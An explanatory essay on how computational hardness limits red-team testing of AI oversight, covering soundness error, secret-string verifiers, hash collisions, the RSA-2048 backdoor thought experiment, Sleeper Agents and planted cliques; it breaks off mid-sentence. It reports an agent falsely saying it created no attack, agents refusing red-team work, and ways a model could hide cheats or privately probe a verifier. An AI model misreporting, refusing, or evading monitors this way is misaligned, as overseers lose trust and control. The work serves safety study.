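# Computational hardness and the limits of red-teaming AI oversight

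## What soundness means and what a red team measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. In an oversight scheme, a weaker judge, human or machine, decides whether to accept the claims or work of a stronger AI. Developers often test such a scheme with an automated red team, an AI system or search algorithm that looks for dishonest evidence the scheme would accept, without a human guiding each attempt. If the search finds little, the developer reports a low error rate. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, gives a reason to be careful with that rate, because some secrets are easy to use but practically impossible to find, and a way of cheating the scheme could be one of them.

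The UK's AI Security Institute treats this as an open research area. The questions in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, include when it is provably impossible for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones, and how to bound the error of such supervision when it is possible.

### An AI submits a code change

Suppose a company asks an AI to rewrite part of the software that runs its data centre. The AI returns eighty thousand lines of code along with evidence that the change is safe: test results, a written argument and perhaps a computer-checkable proof. No engineer will read all of it. A smaller, trusted model and two engineers examine the evidence, run their own checks and decide whether to merge the change.

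*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an existing project of this size, in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 87,245 lines of Rust code and 44,653 lines of machine-checked mathematics. A person reviewed the specifications, which state what each program must do. Automatic checks covered the code and proofs, which no human reviewed.

Code can be faulty even when the evidence for it is good. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "FSC-hard" for AI-written programs that do their job, contain a vulnerability an attacker can reach, and raise no warning from static analysers, the tools that inspect code without running it. Philipp found several similar instances, in which faulty work passed all of the producing agent's own checks and only independent review or deliberately damaged test cases exposed the fault. His data do not show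 whether these were honest mistakes or attempts to game the checks. The difference hardly matters to a company deciding whether to merge the code, since the code is the same either way.

### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists have studied this arrangement, called an interactive proof, since the 1980s. A prover offers evidence for a claim, and a verifier checks it. Here the claim is that the change does nothing harmful. The AI is the prover, and the engineers, the trusted model and their tools together are the verifier.

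Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definition. Prover and verifier exchange messages for a number of rounds, the verifier may flip coins to choose its questions, and at the end it accepts or rejects. A good protocol has two properties:

- Completeness: for every true claim there is an honest prover that gets the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: for every false claim, and for every prover whatsoever, the verifier accepts with probability at most some small number δ.

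A verifier can be perfectly sound just by rejecting everything, or perfectly complete just by accepting everything. Designers can also give up some of one property for the other. Philipp's checkers may reject a correct proof, which reduces coverage, but they must never accept a wrong one. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that an AI verifier working near the limit of its competence may both reject sound arguments and miss flawed ones.

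Completeness requires that one suitable prover exist, so a developer can demonstrate it by building that prover. Soundness must hold for all provers, including those nobody has thought of. Testing can therefore refute soundness by finding one successful cheat, but it cannot prove soundness, however many cheats fail.

### The soundness error depends on who is cheating

A cheating strategy is a way of producing evidence that makes the verifier accept a false claim. To put a number on soundness one has to state which strategies count. For a verifier V and a class C of prover strategies, the soundness error is

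err(V, C) = sup { Pr[V accepts a false claim from P] : P in C }

The supremum, written "sup", is the least upper bound. It equals the maximum when there is one, and it still makes sense if C is infinite and has no single best strategy. The error is not an average over typical provers, so if C contains a thousand hopeless strategies and one that always works, the error is 1.

Cryptographers mostly use two classes of prover to define soundness. Statistical soundness holds against every prover, however much computation it has. Computational soundness holds only against provers limited to efficient computation, and Chen and colleagues note that this weaker guarantee allows more efficient protocols. The class can also be defined by an explicit limit, as in a theorem from *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model with a fixed set of weights produced a given output. The theorem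 treats a particular hash function as ideally random and covers any prover that evaluates it at most Q times. The error is at most Q × 2^-103.4, plus a much smaller term. For a prover that makes 2^60 evaluations, about a billion billion, the bound is roughly 9 in 10^14. Near 2^103 evaluations the bound reaches 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

Two further classes of strategies matter for an oversight scheme. Let D be the strategies that the deployed AI can reach, given its abilities, computing budget and knowledge, and let R be the strategies that the red team found. The same verifier V then has one error against all strategies, another against D, written err(V, D), and a third against R, written err(V, R). A developer wants to know err(V, D), because it describes the system in use, but the red team measures err(V, R), the measured soundness error.

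Adding strategies to a class cannot lower the supremum of the error over that class, so err(V, R) is a lower bound on the error against any class that contains R. Using it as an upper bound for a larger class requires a separate argument that the larger class contains no stronger strategy. R may also include strategies outside D. For example, a human expert on the red team may find an attack that the deployed AI could never carry out, and the measured error can then be too high. The dangerous case is when D contains a strong strategy that R lacks, because the measured error can then be too low.

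*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates the distinction with an experiment. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and the verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to twelve rounds. When told only to argue for a plausible wrong answer, the prover fooled the verifier on 12 questions (6.1%). When also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, it succeeded on 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be chance. R here contains these two strategies, so the measured soundness error is the higher rate, 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues state that these rates cover the two specified strategies and not every prover.

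The same paper contains a guarantee of the other kind. An AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has a complete list of J requirements that a conflict-free schedule must meet. The organiser draws one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J whatever the AI replies, because the AI has no influence on the draw. The guarantee covers every strategy without anyone having to list them, but it can take many checks to be useful. With 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out each check correctly nine times in ten, it takes more than 300 passed checks to bring the bound on false acceptance down to 5%.

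### Playing the dishonest AI

Few oversight schemes have a complete list of requirements. For the rest, developers use adversarial evaluation of oversight, in which a tester plays a dishonest AI and tries to get bad work past the scheme.

The tester first needs a failure that is easy to recognise by some means the verifier lacks. In the data-centre case, this could be code that deletes one marked file on a server the AI should not access. The tester then trains a copy of the deployed model, rewarding it for both deleting the file and getting the oversight scheme's approval. If the copy learns to do both, the scheme has a flaw, which the developer fixes before repeating the test. If the copy cannot learn to do both even after serious effort, the developer has some reason to think the original model could not get comparable sabotage past the scheme.

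This has advantages over waiting for a failure. The tester knows the truth about each submission, and the test uses the model and kind of task the developer cares about, so the developer has little need to extrapolate from weaker systems. The test also works whether or not the deployed AI is honest. But it depends on training finding any strategy the deployed AI could use. In the notation above, R must contain something about as strong as the best of D.

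Researchers have begun to run such tests on a small scale. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward* uses a synthetic version of the word game Codenames, with simulated overseers that have known flaws, and trains models under adversarial incentives of varying strength. Some oversight techniques fully compensated for the flaws but required more computation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It estimates that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 10.0% of the time in a game about backdoors in code, at a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. These estimates don't cover strategies that no player in the games used.

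Philipp's project shows how R becomes small in practice. He first planned to have autonomous AI attackers try to deceive the checks, but the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop. One agent produced an attack before stopping, yet its final report said it had created nothing. Philipp then used a fixed catalogue of seeded defects. In the six classes with a count of seeded defects, 14 of 61 passed the checks, and none did after repairs. During the repairs, however, an outside reviewer examined one newly repaired class and devised two new variants, both of which passed. Philipp concludes that seeding tests the checks against attacks someone can name, and that a clean second run shows that the repairs stop those attacks but doesn't show that they would stop a new variant.

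A red team can therefore find nothing because the scheme is strong, because the search was weak, or because the searcher declined to search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, especially when red teams had limited access or resources. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes, AI models now often both generate the attacks and judge whether they succeeded, so errors in judging can distort the count of successful attacks.

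Red-team results are also subject to sampling error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how rare a failure must be before a test of feasible size stops being informative. More trials of the same strategies reduce sampling error but do not add a missing strategy to R.

### What makes a strategy hard to find

Whether a red team with a large budget would eventually find the missing strategy is a question about computation, and stating it requires a few standard concepts.

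An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. Trying every string of n bits takes 2^n steps, so it is not efficient. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because an encryption scheme is of little use if only a few of its keys are secure. Anyone who wants to hide a cheat reliably needs average-case hardness for the same reason.

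A one-way function is easy to compute but hard on average to reverse. Formally, f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it and if no efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, can find any input with the same output, except with negligible probability. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every fixed k, where n is the input length. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large primes, which is fast to compute, but recovering the primes from the product appears to take ordinary computers a very long time.

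A trapdoor is secret information that makes an otherwise hard problem easy for its holder. Digital signatures rely on this kind of asymmetry. The signer has a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer can easily use the private key to produce a short tag for any message, and anyone can check the tag with the public key. No efficient algorithm can forge a tag for a new message without the private key, even given valid tags for many other messages.

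Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test T accepts samples from X and samples from Y with probabilities that differ only negligibly. The distributions can still be very different. For instance, a pseudorandom generator might stretch 128 random bits into a million bits that pass every efficient test of randomness, although it can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. Suppose a verifier with a hidden flaw is computationally indistinguishable from one without it. An automated red team with a realistic budget is itself an efficient test, so its results must be almost the same for both verifiers, and the developer cannot use them to determine which one is in use.

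All of this depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them. Even this weaker statement was still unproved in late November 2026, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

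### A verifier with one secret string

The gap between measured and real soundness error can be as wide as possible even without advanced cryptography. Suppose a verifier judges every code change perfectly, except that it accepts any evidence containing a secret, randomly chosen 128-bit string s.

There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38. If a red team can only submit evidence and see the verdict, and it tries a trillion strings, one per test, its chance of hitting s is about 3 in 10^27. Choosing the strings carefully does not improve this chance, because a rejection rules out only the string just tried. Running a trillion tests per second since the Big Bang would have succeeded with a probability of roughly one in a billion. If each of the original trillion submissions were filled with a gigabyte of random bits, it would contain about eight billion candidate strings, but the chance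 of success would rise only to about 2 in 10^17.

The red team therefore measures a soundness error of zero whether or not any prover in D holds s. If one does, it pastes s into the evidence and wins every time, so err(V, D) is 1. If none does, the verifier is nearly perfect.

Computational soundness does not rule out the winning strategy, even though finding s is infeasible, because the strategy is a short program with s already written into it and is therefore efficient. Cryptographers avoid this problem by fixing the prover's program before drawing the secret, which gives a prover with q guesses a chance of at most q/2^128. Nobody can assume that order for a deployed AI, because the AI might have received the secret or chosen it.

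A red team that is allowed to read the verifier's code has an easier job, because it can see s in the file. A one-way function f narrows this advantage. The verifier can store f(s) instead of s and compare it with f applied to each input, much as a website checks a password without storing it. Someone reading the code would still notice an odd comparison, but could not work out which string satisfies it.

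A real check can lose its guarantee in the same way. Freivalds' test checks whether a matrix C is the product of A and B without redoing the multiplication. It draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If whoever produced C did not know r, a wrong C passes the basic version, with exact arithmetic, with probability at most one half, and repetition makes this as small as desired. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) applies the test to hardware benchmarks, where publishing the seed that generates r lets others re-run the check. But a producer who knows the seed in advance can compute r, and the test then gives no bound on the error. The paper's remedy is to derive r from the submitted output, so that the producer has to commit to C before r is determined.

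## Who could use a cheating strategy that testers cannot find

A verifier that accepts a secret string does no harm until some prover has the string. This suggests a strong reply to the worry about hidden cheats. The deployed AI is itself an efficient algorithm, so if no efficient search can find a way to fool the verifier, the AI cannot find one either.

Cryptographers treat many systems as secure even though evidence for false claims exists, because producing that evidence would take longer than any attacker can wait. Whether the same reasoning applies to an oversight scheme depends on what advantages the deployed AI has over its testers.

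### Argument systems and hash collisions

An argument system is an interactive proof with computational soundness only. *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) gave the standard design, which lets a prover vouch for a long computation while sending very little data. The prover first writes its evidence in a redundant format called a probabilistically checkable proof, where a false claim causes errors in so many places that a verifier who reads a few random ones will probably find an error. The prover keeps this long proof and sends only a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function, which turns inputs of any length into outputs of a fixed length n. The verifier then names a few places, and the prover reveals their contents, along with intermediate hashes that let the verifier check them against the fingerprint.

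The fingerprint should stop the prover from rewriting the text after seeing the questions. Rewriting remains possible in principle because many texts share each fingerprint. Two texts with the same fingerprint form a collision, and a prover with enough collisions could answer each question from a different text. Acceptable evidence for false claims therefore exists, but no efficient prover can compute it as long as collisions are infeasible to find.

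Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover derives the questions from the fingerprint and produces a short certificate that anyone can check. Chen and colleagues describe the successors of these two designs as already in wide practical use. In their own protocols, the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation under statistical soundness but stays constant under computational soundness, the weaker guarantee.

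Every hash function with n-bit outputs has collisions, which are pairs of different strings with the same output, because there are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2^n outputs. For a good function with n = 256, a general search for a collision takes about 2^128 evaluations. But a program that prints a collision can be tiny, since it only has to contain the two strings. Rogaway (2006) pointed out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that an efficient collision-finder therefore always exists, though people may be unable to write it down. Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* that calling a hash function collision resistant means that "no human being knows the algorithm".

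Theorists usually avoid the difficulty as they do with a secret string, by drawing the hash function at random from a large family after the attacker has fixed its program. Rogaway objected that this doesn't describe practice, since the US standards agency NIST never indicated that it had chosen SHA-1, then a common hash function, at random. He proposed that each security theorem come with an explicit procedure for turning any working attack on a protocol into a collision. Then nobody can break the protocol unless they can also find collisions. In the strongest version, the procedure only needs to run the attacker, so it works even if the attacker is a sealed device or a human brain whose workings nobody understands.

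This kind of ignorance can end, as it did for SHA-1 in 2017, when researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision after roughly 2^63 evaluations of the hash function. A short program that prints the collision had always been possible, but writing it required knowing the collision.

### When the reply holds

Rogaway's procedure has a direct counterpart in AI testing. Suppose the deployed AI makes Kilian's verifier accept a false claim. A tester with a copy of the AI can restart it from the moment after it sent the fingerprint, ask about other places, and repeat this many times. No single text supports the false claim, so some of the answers will conflict. Conflicting answers contain a collision, which the tester obtains without understanding how the AI found it.

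More generally, suppose the deployed prover starts with some information and finds its best strategy in c steps of computation. A tester who has the same information and can run c steps can use the same procedure and succeed equally often, so the measured soundness error is a fair guide to the real one. The reply therefore holds if the deployed prover has no more computation, time or information than the tester, and if the tester's copy really tries. Philipp's attacking agents had the ability but refused or stopped.

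Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, give a similar reassurance about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They started with a classifier that errs with a small probability α on ordinary inputs and a much larger probability β under attack. They attached a short digital signature to every input and had a new classifier reject inputs whose signatures did not match. An efficient attacker cannot forge signatures, so the error stays at about α, but an attacker with unlimited computation can forge one for an altered input by exhaustive search and still succeeds at a rate near β.

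The learning task is artificial, and they left open whether anything similar works for practical problems such as image classification. Conversely, they proved that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost certainly have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. The reassurance therefore requires the same kind of average-case hardness that makes hidden cheats possible. In their construction, anyone who holds the signing key for an input can also attack it immediately.

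Argument systems can also fail because their guarantees rely on idealised assumptions. The guarantee for Micali's certificates treats the hash function as ideally random, which no real function is. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* discusses an attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov on proof systems of the kind used in blockchains. Green calls the attack real but wildly contrived. It still lets an efficient prover get a false statement accepted, so computational soundness in an idealised model does not always carry over to the system people run.

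### How a deployed AI can get ahead of its testers

Someone who trains a model can choose a secret and build it in. An attacker who only poisons the training data with chosen examples may manage something similar, and inspecting the examples one at a time may not reveal it. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* reproduces the abstract of an experiment that used 90 attributes matching Hitler's biography, each harmless and not enough to identify him by itself. A model further trained on these attributes took on a Hitler persona. Whoever planted a secret can give it to the deployed prover.

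An AI with more computing power than its testers could find a cheating strategy without help from a human adversary. Suppose a random attempt to fool the verifier succeeds with probability 2^-60. A red team that makes 2^50 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of success, and a deployed AI that makes 2^60 attempts has about a 63% chance. The AI would have to make its attempts privately, on a copy of the verifier, because a long run of rejected submissions would expose it. A developer can reduce the imbalance by testing with the strongest model available and using more compute on each test than the AI can use on each task. But scalable oversight is meant for cases where the supervisor is weaker than the AI. One protocol, prover-estimator debate, relies on the estimator, an AI that judges how likely the prover's claims are to be true, having more compute than the prover by a certain factor. AISI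 lists this requirement as an open problem.

Training can itself search for a cheating strategy, even if nobody intends it to. If the verifier's verdict is part of the reward, each training step pushes the AI towards whatever the verifier accepts. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI considered an exploit more likely in this situation, and less likely if the AI's training goal is largely independent of the overseer's output. But a red team that runs the same kind of training for equally long should find similar exploits, so only testers with a smaller budget should be unable to find them.

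Some information is available only in deployment, such as the day's news, the names of real servers, or messages from other systems. Ordinary training could easily produce a model that behaves differently on this information, because the training data never covered it. Testers can easily fake much of it, including dates and server names, but they cannot forge some of it, such as a message with a valid digital signature. Memory can create the same gap between testing and deployment. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proves a protocol sound provided the verifier can return the prover to an earlier state, and warns that soundness fails if the prover keeps outside storage that the verifier does not rewind.

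Long training can also store the results of computation that a tester lacks the computing power to repeat. Complexity theorists call such stored help non-uniform advice. It is a string that depends only on the length of the input, and the algorithm receives it without having to compute it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed how far such advice can distort estimates of security. They gave strong evidence that attacks on AES-128, RSA-3072 and other standard systems exist with running times well below the 2^128 steps that the usual security conjectures require. Using these attacks would take much more computation than using conventional ones, because somebody would first have to find them. Bernstein and Lange concluded that users face no new risk and that the standard definitions are flawed because they leave out the computation needed to find an attack.

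A model's weights are advice in the complexity-theory sense, information computed beforehand, and the developer has to compute them through training. A training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations amounts to about 2^93 steps. A search of 2^128 steps would take some thirty billion times as many, so ordinary training will not break a sound cipher by brute force. Training could still pick up a cheat that takes more computation to find than a red team has but less than a training run uses, such as a subtle pattern in the verifier's mistakes across billions of examples.

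Testers who use the same weights have the same advice, but they may not be able to extract it. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak consider a model that behaves well in one context and in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would behave maliciously. Anyone who has the second context can confirm the problem by running the model on it, but no current method reliably produces that context. They allow that a model might know such a context exists without being able to construct it. They expect these cases to be the smaller part of the problem in practice, and think that solving only the others would remove a lot of risk.

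Finally, a prover can choose the problem the verifier has to solve. Someone who multiplies two large primes, for example, already knows the factors that others would struggle to recover. An AI that writes eighty thousand lines of code decides most of what the verifier will examine, so it could start from a flaw and build the rest around it. It needs no planted secret and no more computing power than the verifier. Training could unintentionally reward this if work with well-hidden flaws won approval more often than honest work. Learning to produce such work is also easier than learning to design cryptographic puzzles.

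A red team is in a better position here than with a planted secret, because it plays the prover and can also start from a flaw and see whether the verifier catches it. If training rewards the deployed AI for submissions built this way, a red-team copy trained with the same reward has a good chance of learning to produce them too. The verifier may still have no efficient way to find the flaw in a finished submission.

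### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

A model could be unsafe even if neither its testers nor the model itself can produce an input that makes it misbehave. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a thought experiment by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that shows how. Suppose a model checks every input for the factors of RSA-2048, misbehaves if it finds them, and otherwise behaves perfectly. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the company RSA published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger wrote.

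The developer tries to remove any bad behaviour by adversarial training. A second AI, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and training then penalises the model for that behaviour. The adversary may understand the model completely and still fail, because it would have to factor the number to demonstrate the behaviour. Checking two proposed factors takes a single multiplication, but finding the factors of a large number takes far more computation. As of 2020, according to SciTechDaily, the largest number of this type ever factored had 829 bits, and factoring it took 2,700 years of processor time across tens of thousands of machines. By the usual running-time formula for the best published method on ordinary computers, a 2048-bit number takes roughly 200 billion times as much work.

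The model does not contain the factors either, so it does not misbehave until somebody publishes them. Suppose it serves as the trusted model inside a verifier, and its misbehaviour is to approve everything. Before the factors are published, no prover can exploit it, and the measured soundness error of zero is correct. Afterwards, every prover that has seen the factors can fool the verifier every time. The true error rises from 0 to 1 without any change to the verifier. Comparing the tester with the prover at the time of testing would not have predicted this, because neither had the factors yet.

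Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The date is a simple candidate, because a model trained on a lot of web text may be able to estimate when an input was written. A model could even misbehave only on an input that may not exist, such as one whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such an input probably exists, but nobody has proved it, so the adversary cannot show that the model would ever misbehave.

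The example is weaker against a tester who can read and edit the model. If the comparison with RSA-2048 is visible, the tester can make it always succeed and see how the model behaves. The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern models in which no efficient reader could find such a comparison. Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed further, lets the adversary describe a dangerous input without producing it.

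A model that cannot tell testing from deployment could still misbehave at random, rarely enough that the first failure might come in deployment. Hubinger analyses this risk by assuming that every use has the same unknown probability of failure, with all values equally likely beforehand. After m uses without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next n uses is n/(m + n + 1). A million clean tests followed by ten thousand uses gives about 1%, but a million tests followed by a million uses gives about 50%. The calculation assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, which is hard to guarantee if the model searches for differences between them.

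### Whether training could hide a cheat unaided

An AI can have more computing power or more recent information than its testers without anyone planting anything in it. But something has to put a trigger that testers cannot produce into the model, along with the bad behaviour it sets off. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats ordinary training as if it were the adversary that does this. The comparison concerns deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is in training. ARC warns that the comparison is hard to calibrate, because an adversary without limits always wins and any particular limit may be unrealistic.

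There are good reasons to doubt that gradient descent, the standard training method, would build the RSA-2048 model. It adjusts weights to reduce errors on training examples. The factors never appear in those examples, so training doesn't reward the model for recognising them or responding to them in a particular way. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions in its own impossibility theorem. Size may be another obstacle, because most encryption techniques require large circuits. AISI asks whether the known results on the hardness of detecting backdoors would change for models that consist of a small circuit on top of heuristic functions. The theorems prove that an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour, but not that gradient descent would find one.

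Training may not need to build a precise trigger. A capable model can already check a factorisation by writing a short program to multiply the factors. If it also had a general policy of behaving well until it saw evidence that no tester could have produced, a published factorisation would count as such evidence. In training, that policy would look the same as honest behaviour and earn the same reward, so gradient descent would not directly favour creating or removing it. Whether training tends to produce such policies is an empirical question about how models generalise, which hardness assumptions cannot settle.

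Experiments give some evidence that triggers can arise by generalisation. The abstract in Schneier on Security also describes "inductive backdoors", in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. Researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first. The researchers designed the data to have this effect, so the result does not show how often such triggers arise by accident. The trigger was also easy to find, since a tester could try every year of the past century in a few minutes.

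Testing could push a model towards triggers that are harder to find. Adversarial training penalises the bad behaviour that the adversary discovers, so any that survives is behaviour the adversary missed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. Adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. Those models had backdoors before adversarial training began, and a model with a weaker tendency to misbehave might lose it. Still, a standard safety technique made the triggers narrower without anyone designing them that way.

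ARC also finds it much more plausible that a trained network would hide a behaviour informally than with exact cryptography, because most networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them. Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately can keep the key secret, but in ordinary training the developer can observe the whole process, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. In ARC's construction, a defender with the key could easily tell the altered model from the original, and ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might help in a similar way. Nobody yet has a reliable method for extracting a hidden condition from that information.

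## Planted problems and how they hide a pattern in data

A dishonest prover can hide a flaw in the evidence instead of relying on a secret flaw in the verifier. It can spread the flaw over so many items that each one looks normal and only the overall pattern is wrong. Computer scientists study this through planted problems, in which someone hides a structure in otherwise random data and someone else tries to find it, or at least tell that it is there. Hiding the structure takes very little computation, but finding it can take more computation than anyone has available.

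### The planted clique problem

The best-studied planted problem concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some pairs of them. A clique is a group of vertices with a link between every pair. Planting a clique takes three steps:

1. Take n vertices, toss a fair coin for each pair, and link the pair if the coin shows heads.
2. Choose k of the vertices at random.
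3. Add every missing link between the chosen vertices.

The searcher sees only the finished graph. In the detection task, the searcher must decide whether all three steps produced the graph or only the first. In the recovery task, the searcher must name the k chosen vertices. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) requires that the rates of false alarms and misses both tend to zero as n grows for detection to count as successful.

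Anyone who recovers a large clique has also detected it. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, cite a proof by Hirahara and Shimizu that efficient detection would also make efficient recovery possible. A verifier therefore gains little by trying to learn only whether something is hidden, and not where.

Suppose the graph has n = 1,000,000 vertices and the clique has k = 200. The graph has about 250 billion links, and planting the clique adds about 10,000. The total number of links in a random graph of this size has a standard deviation of about 350,000, so the extra links are too few to stand out. Counting the links at each vertex does not help much either, because an ordinary vertex has about 500,000 links with a standard deviation of 500, and a member of the clique gains only about 100.

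### Two thresholds

Random graphs contain some cliques by chance, but only small ones. The expected number of cliques with k vertices is

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

The first factor counts the groups of k vertices, and the second is the probability that all k(k−1)/2 pairs in a group are linked. As k grows, the second factor shrinks much faster than the first grows. For large n, the largest chance clique has close to 2 log₂ n vertices, which is about 40 for a million vertices, though the exact formula gives 33. The expected number of chance cliques with 200 vertices is about 10^-5165. A clique of 200 is therefore conclusive evidence of planting, and a searcher with unlimited computation would always find it.

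Efficient algorithms need a much larger clique, of around √n vertices, or 1,000 in the example. The simplest method reviewed by Kunisky and Mao picks the k vertices with the most links. It works once k is a large enough multiple of √(n log n), because members of the clique then have more links than any vertex outside it. A better method writes the graph as a table of numbers and computes an eigenvector, which roughly means finding a dominant pattern in the table. Random links produce patterns whose strength is proportional to √n, and the clique produces one whose strength is about k, so the clique stands out when k is a large enough multiple of √n. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov proved in 1998 that this method recovers cliques of at least 10√n vertices. A later method, which passes messages between neighbouring vertices, recovers cliques as small as about 0.61√n vertices in time roughly proportional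 to the size of the graph.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding planted cliques whose size k grows more slowly than √n. The planted clique conjecture is that none exists if k is at most n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. If the conjecture is true, there is a wide range of clique sizes between the two thresholds where the data contain enough information to identify the clique but no efficient algorithm can find it.

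### What the thresholds mean for a graph of a million vertices

A clique of 200 is not necessarily hidden from every efficient method, even though its size lies between 40 and 1,000. The conjecture concerns how the clique's size grows with n, and polynomial-time algorithms can find a clique whose size is a fixed fraction of √n, such as 0.2√n, though they take longer than they do for larger cliques.

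One way to do this, also due to Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, is to guess a few members of the clique. Suppose the searcher picks four vertices that are all linked to each other and keeps only the vertices linked to all four. About 62,500 vertices remain by chance. If the four belong to the clique, its other 196 members remain too, which is about 0.78 times the square root of 62,500 and large enough for the message-passing method. A random guess is right about once in 10^13 attempts, and each attempt takes about 4 × 10^9 steps, so the whole search needs about 4 × 10^22 steps, or 11 hours on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second. Kunisky and Mao reduced the running time for cliques of this relative size to about n^3.25, which is 3 × 10^19 steps here, leaving out constant factors that may be large.

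Finding a clique of 200 among a million vertices thus takes a lot of computation, but it is feasible. A clique of 50 is much harder to find, because the guessing method then needs eight correct vertices at once and about 3 × 10^33 steps, which would take the same machine some 80 million years. In general, halving the size of a small clique multiplies the running time of the best known methods by about n.

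Exhaustive search is faster here than in many hard problems. Finding any clique clearly larger than 2 log₂ n is enough to prove that someone planted one, so a searcher can check only groups of about that size instead of every subset of the vertices. This takes n^(O(log n)) steps, a quasi-polynomial running time that grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2^n.

A graph of a million vertices contains about 10^192 groups of 40 vertices. A search that builds cliques one vertex at a time, and abandons a group as soon as a link is missing, visits only about 10^47 groups. At 10^18 groups per second, this still takes about 3 × 10^21 years. In a graph of 1,000 vertices, the same search visits about 3 × 10^11 groups, which an ordinary computer can do within a day. A planted clique therefore needs a large amount of data around it to be about as safe from exhaustive search as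 a 128-bit key, which takes up only 16 bytes.

### Evidence that no fast method exists

A proof of the planted clique conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so nobody expects one soon. Most of the evidence for the conjecture consists of theorems showing that particular families of algorithms fail.

In 1992 Mark Jerrum showed that Metropolis search, a random walk that adds and removes vertices with a preference for larger cliques, can get stuck for a very long time without finding the planted clique. But Kunisky and Mao note that this search fails even when the planted clique has around √n vertices, although other fast methods and a variant of the same search find cliques of that size. The failure of a single algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the problem itself is hard.

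Later theorems cover broader families of algorithms, including statistical-query algorithms. These query the average of some quantity over the source of the data, receive an answer accurate only to within a set margin, and never examine individual data points. Many standard learning methods fit this description, and researchers have proved lower bounds for planted clique that apply to all of them at once.

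In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) studied sum-of-squares programs, a powerful family of optimisation methods that can compute an upper limit on the size of a graph's largest clique. Programs of higher degree d give tighter limits but take longer, about n^(O(d)) steps for a graph with n vertices. They proved that on a random graph the program almost always gives a limit of at least n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) for some constant c > 0. The largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n vertices, but at low degrees the program cannot rule out one with nearly √n. Honest provers therefore also could not use such a program to certify that their data contain no planted clique. Kunisky and Mao add that the bound does not quite cover every size below √n.

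The low-degree method is easier to apply and has become the most common source of such evidence. Let Q be the distribution of purely random data and P the distribution with something planted. The method considers every statistic f that is a polynomial of degree at most D in the data and computes

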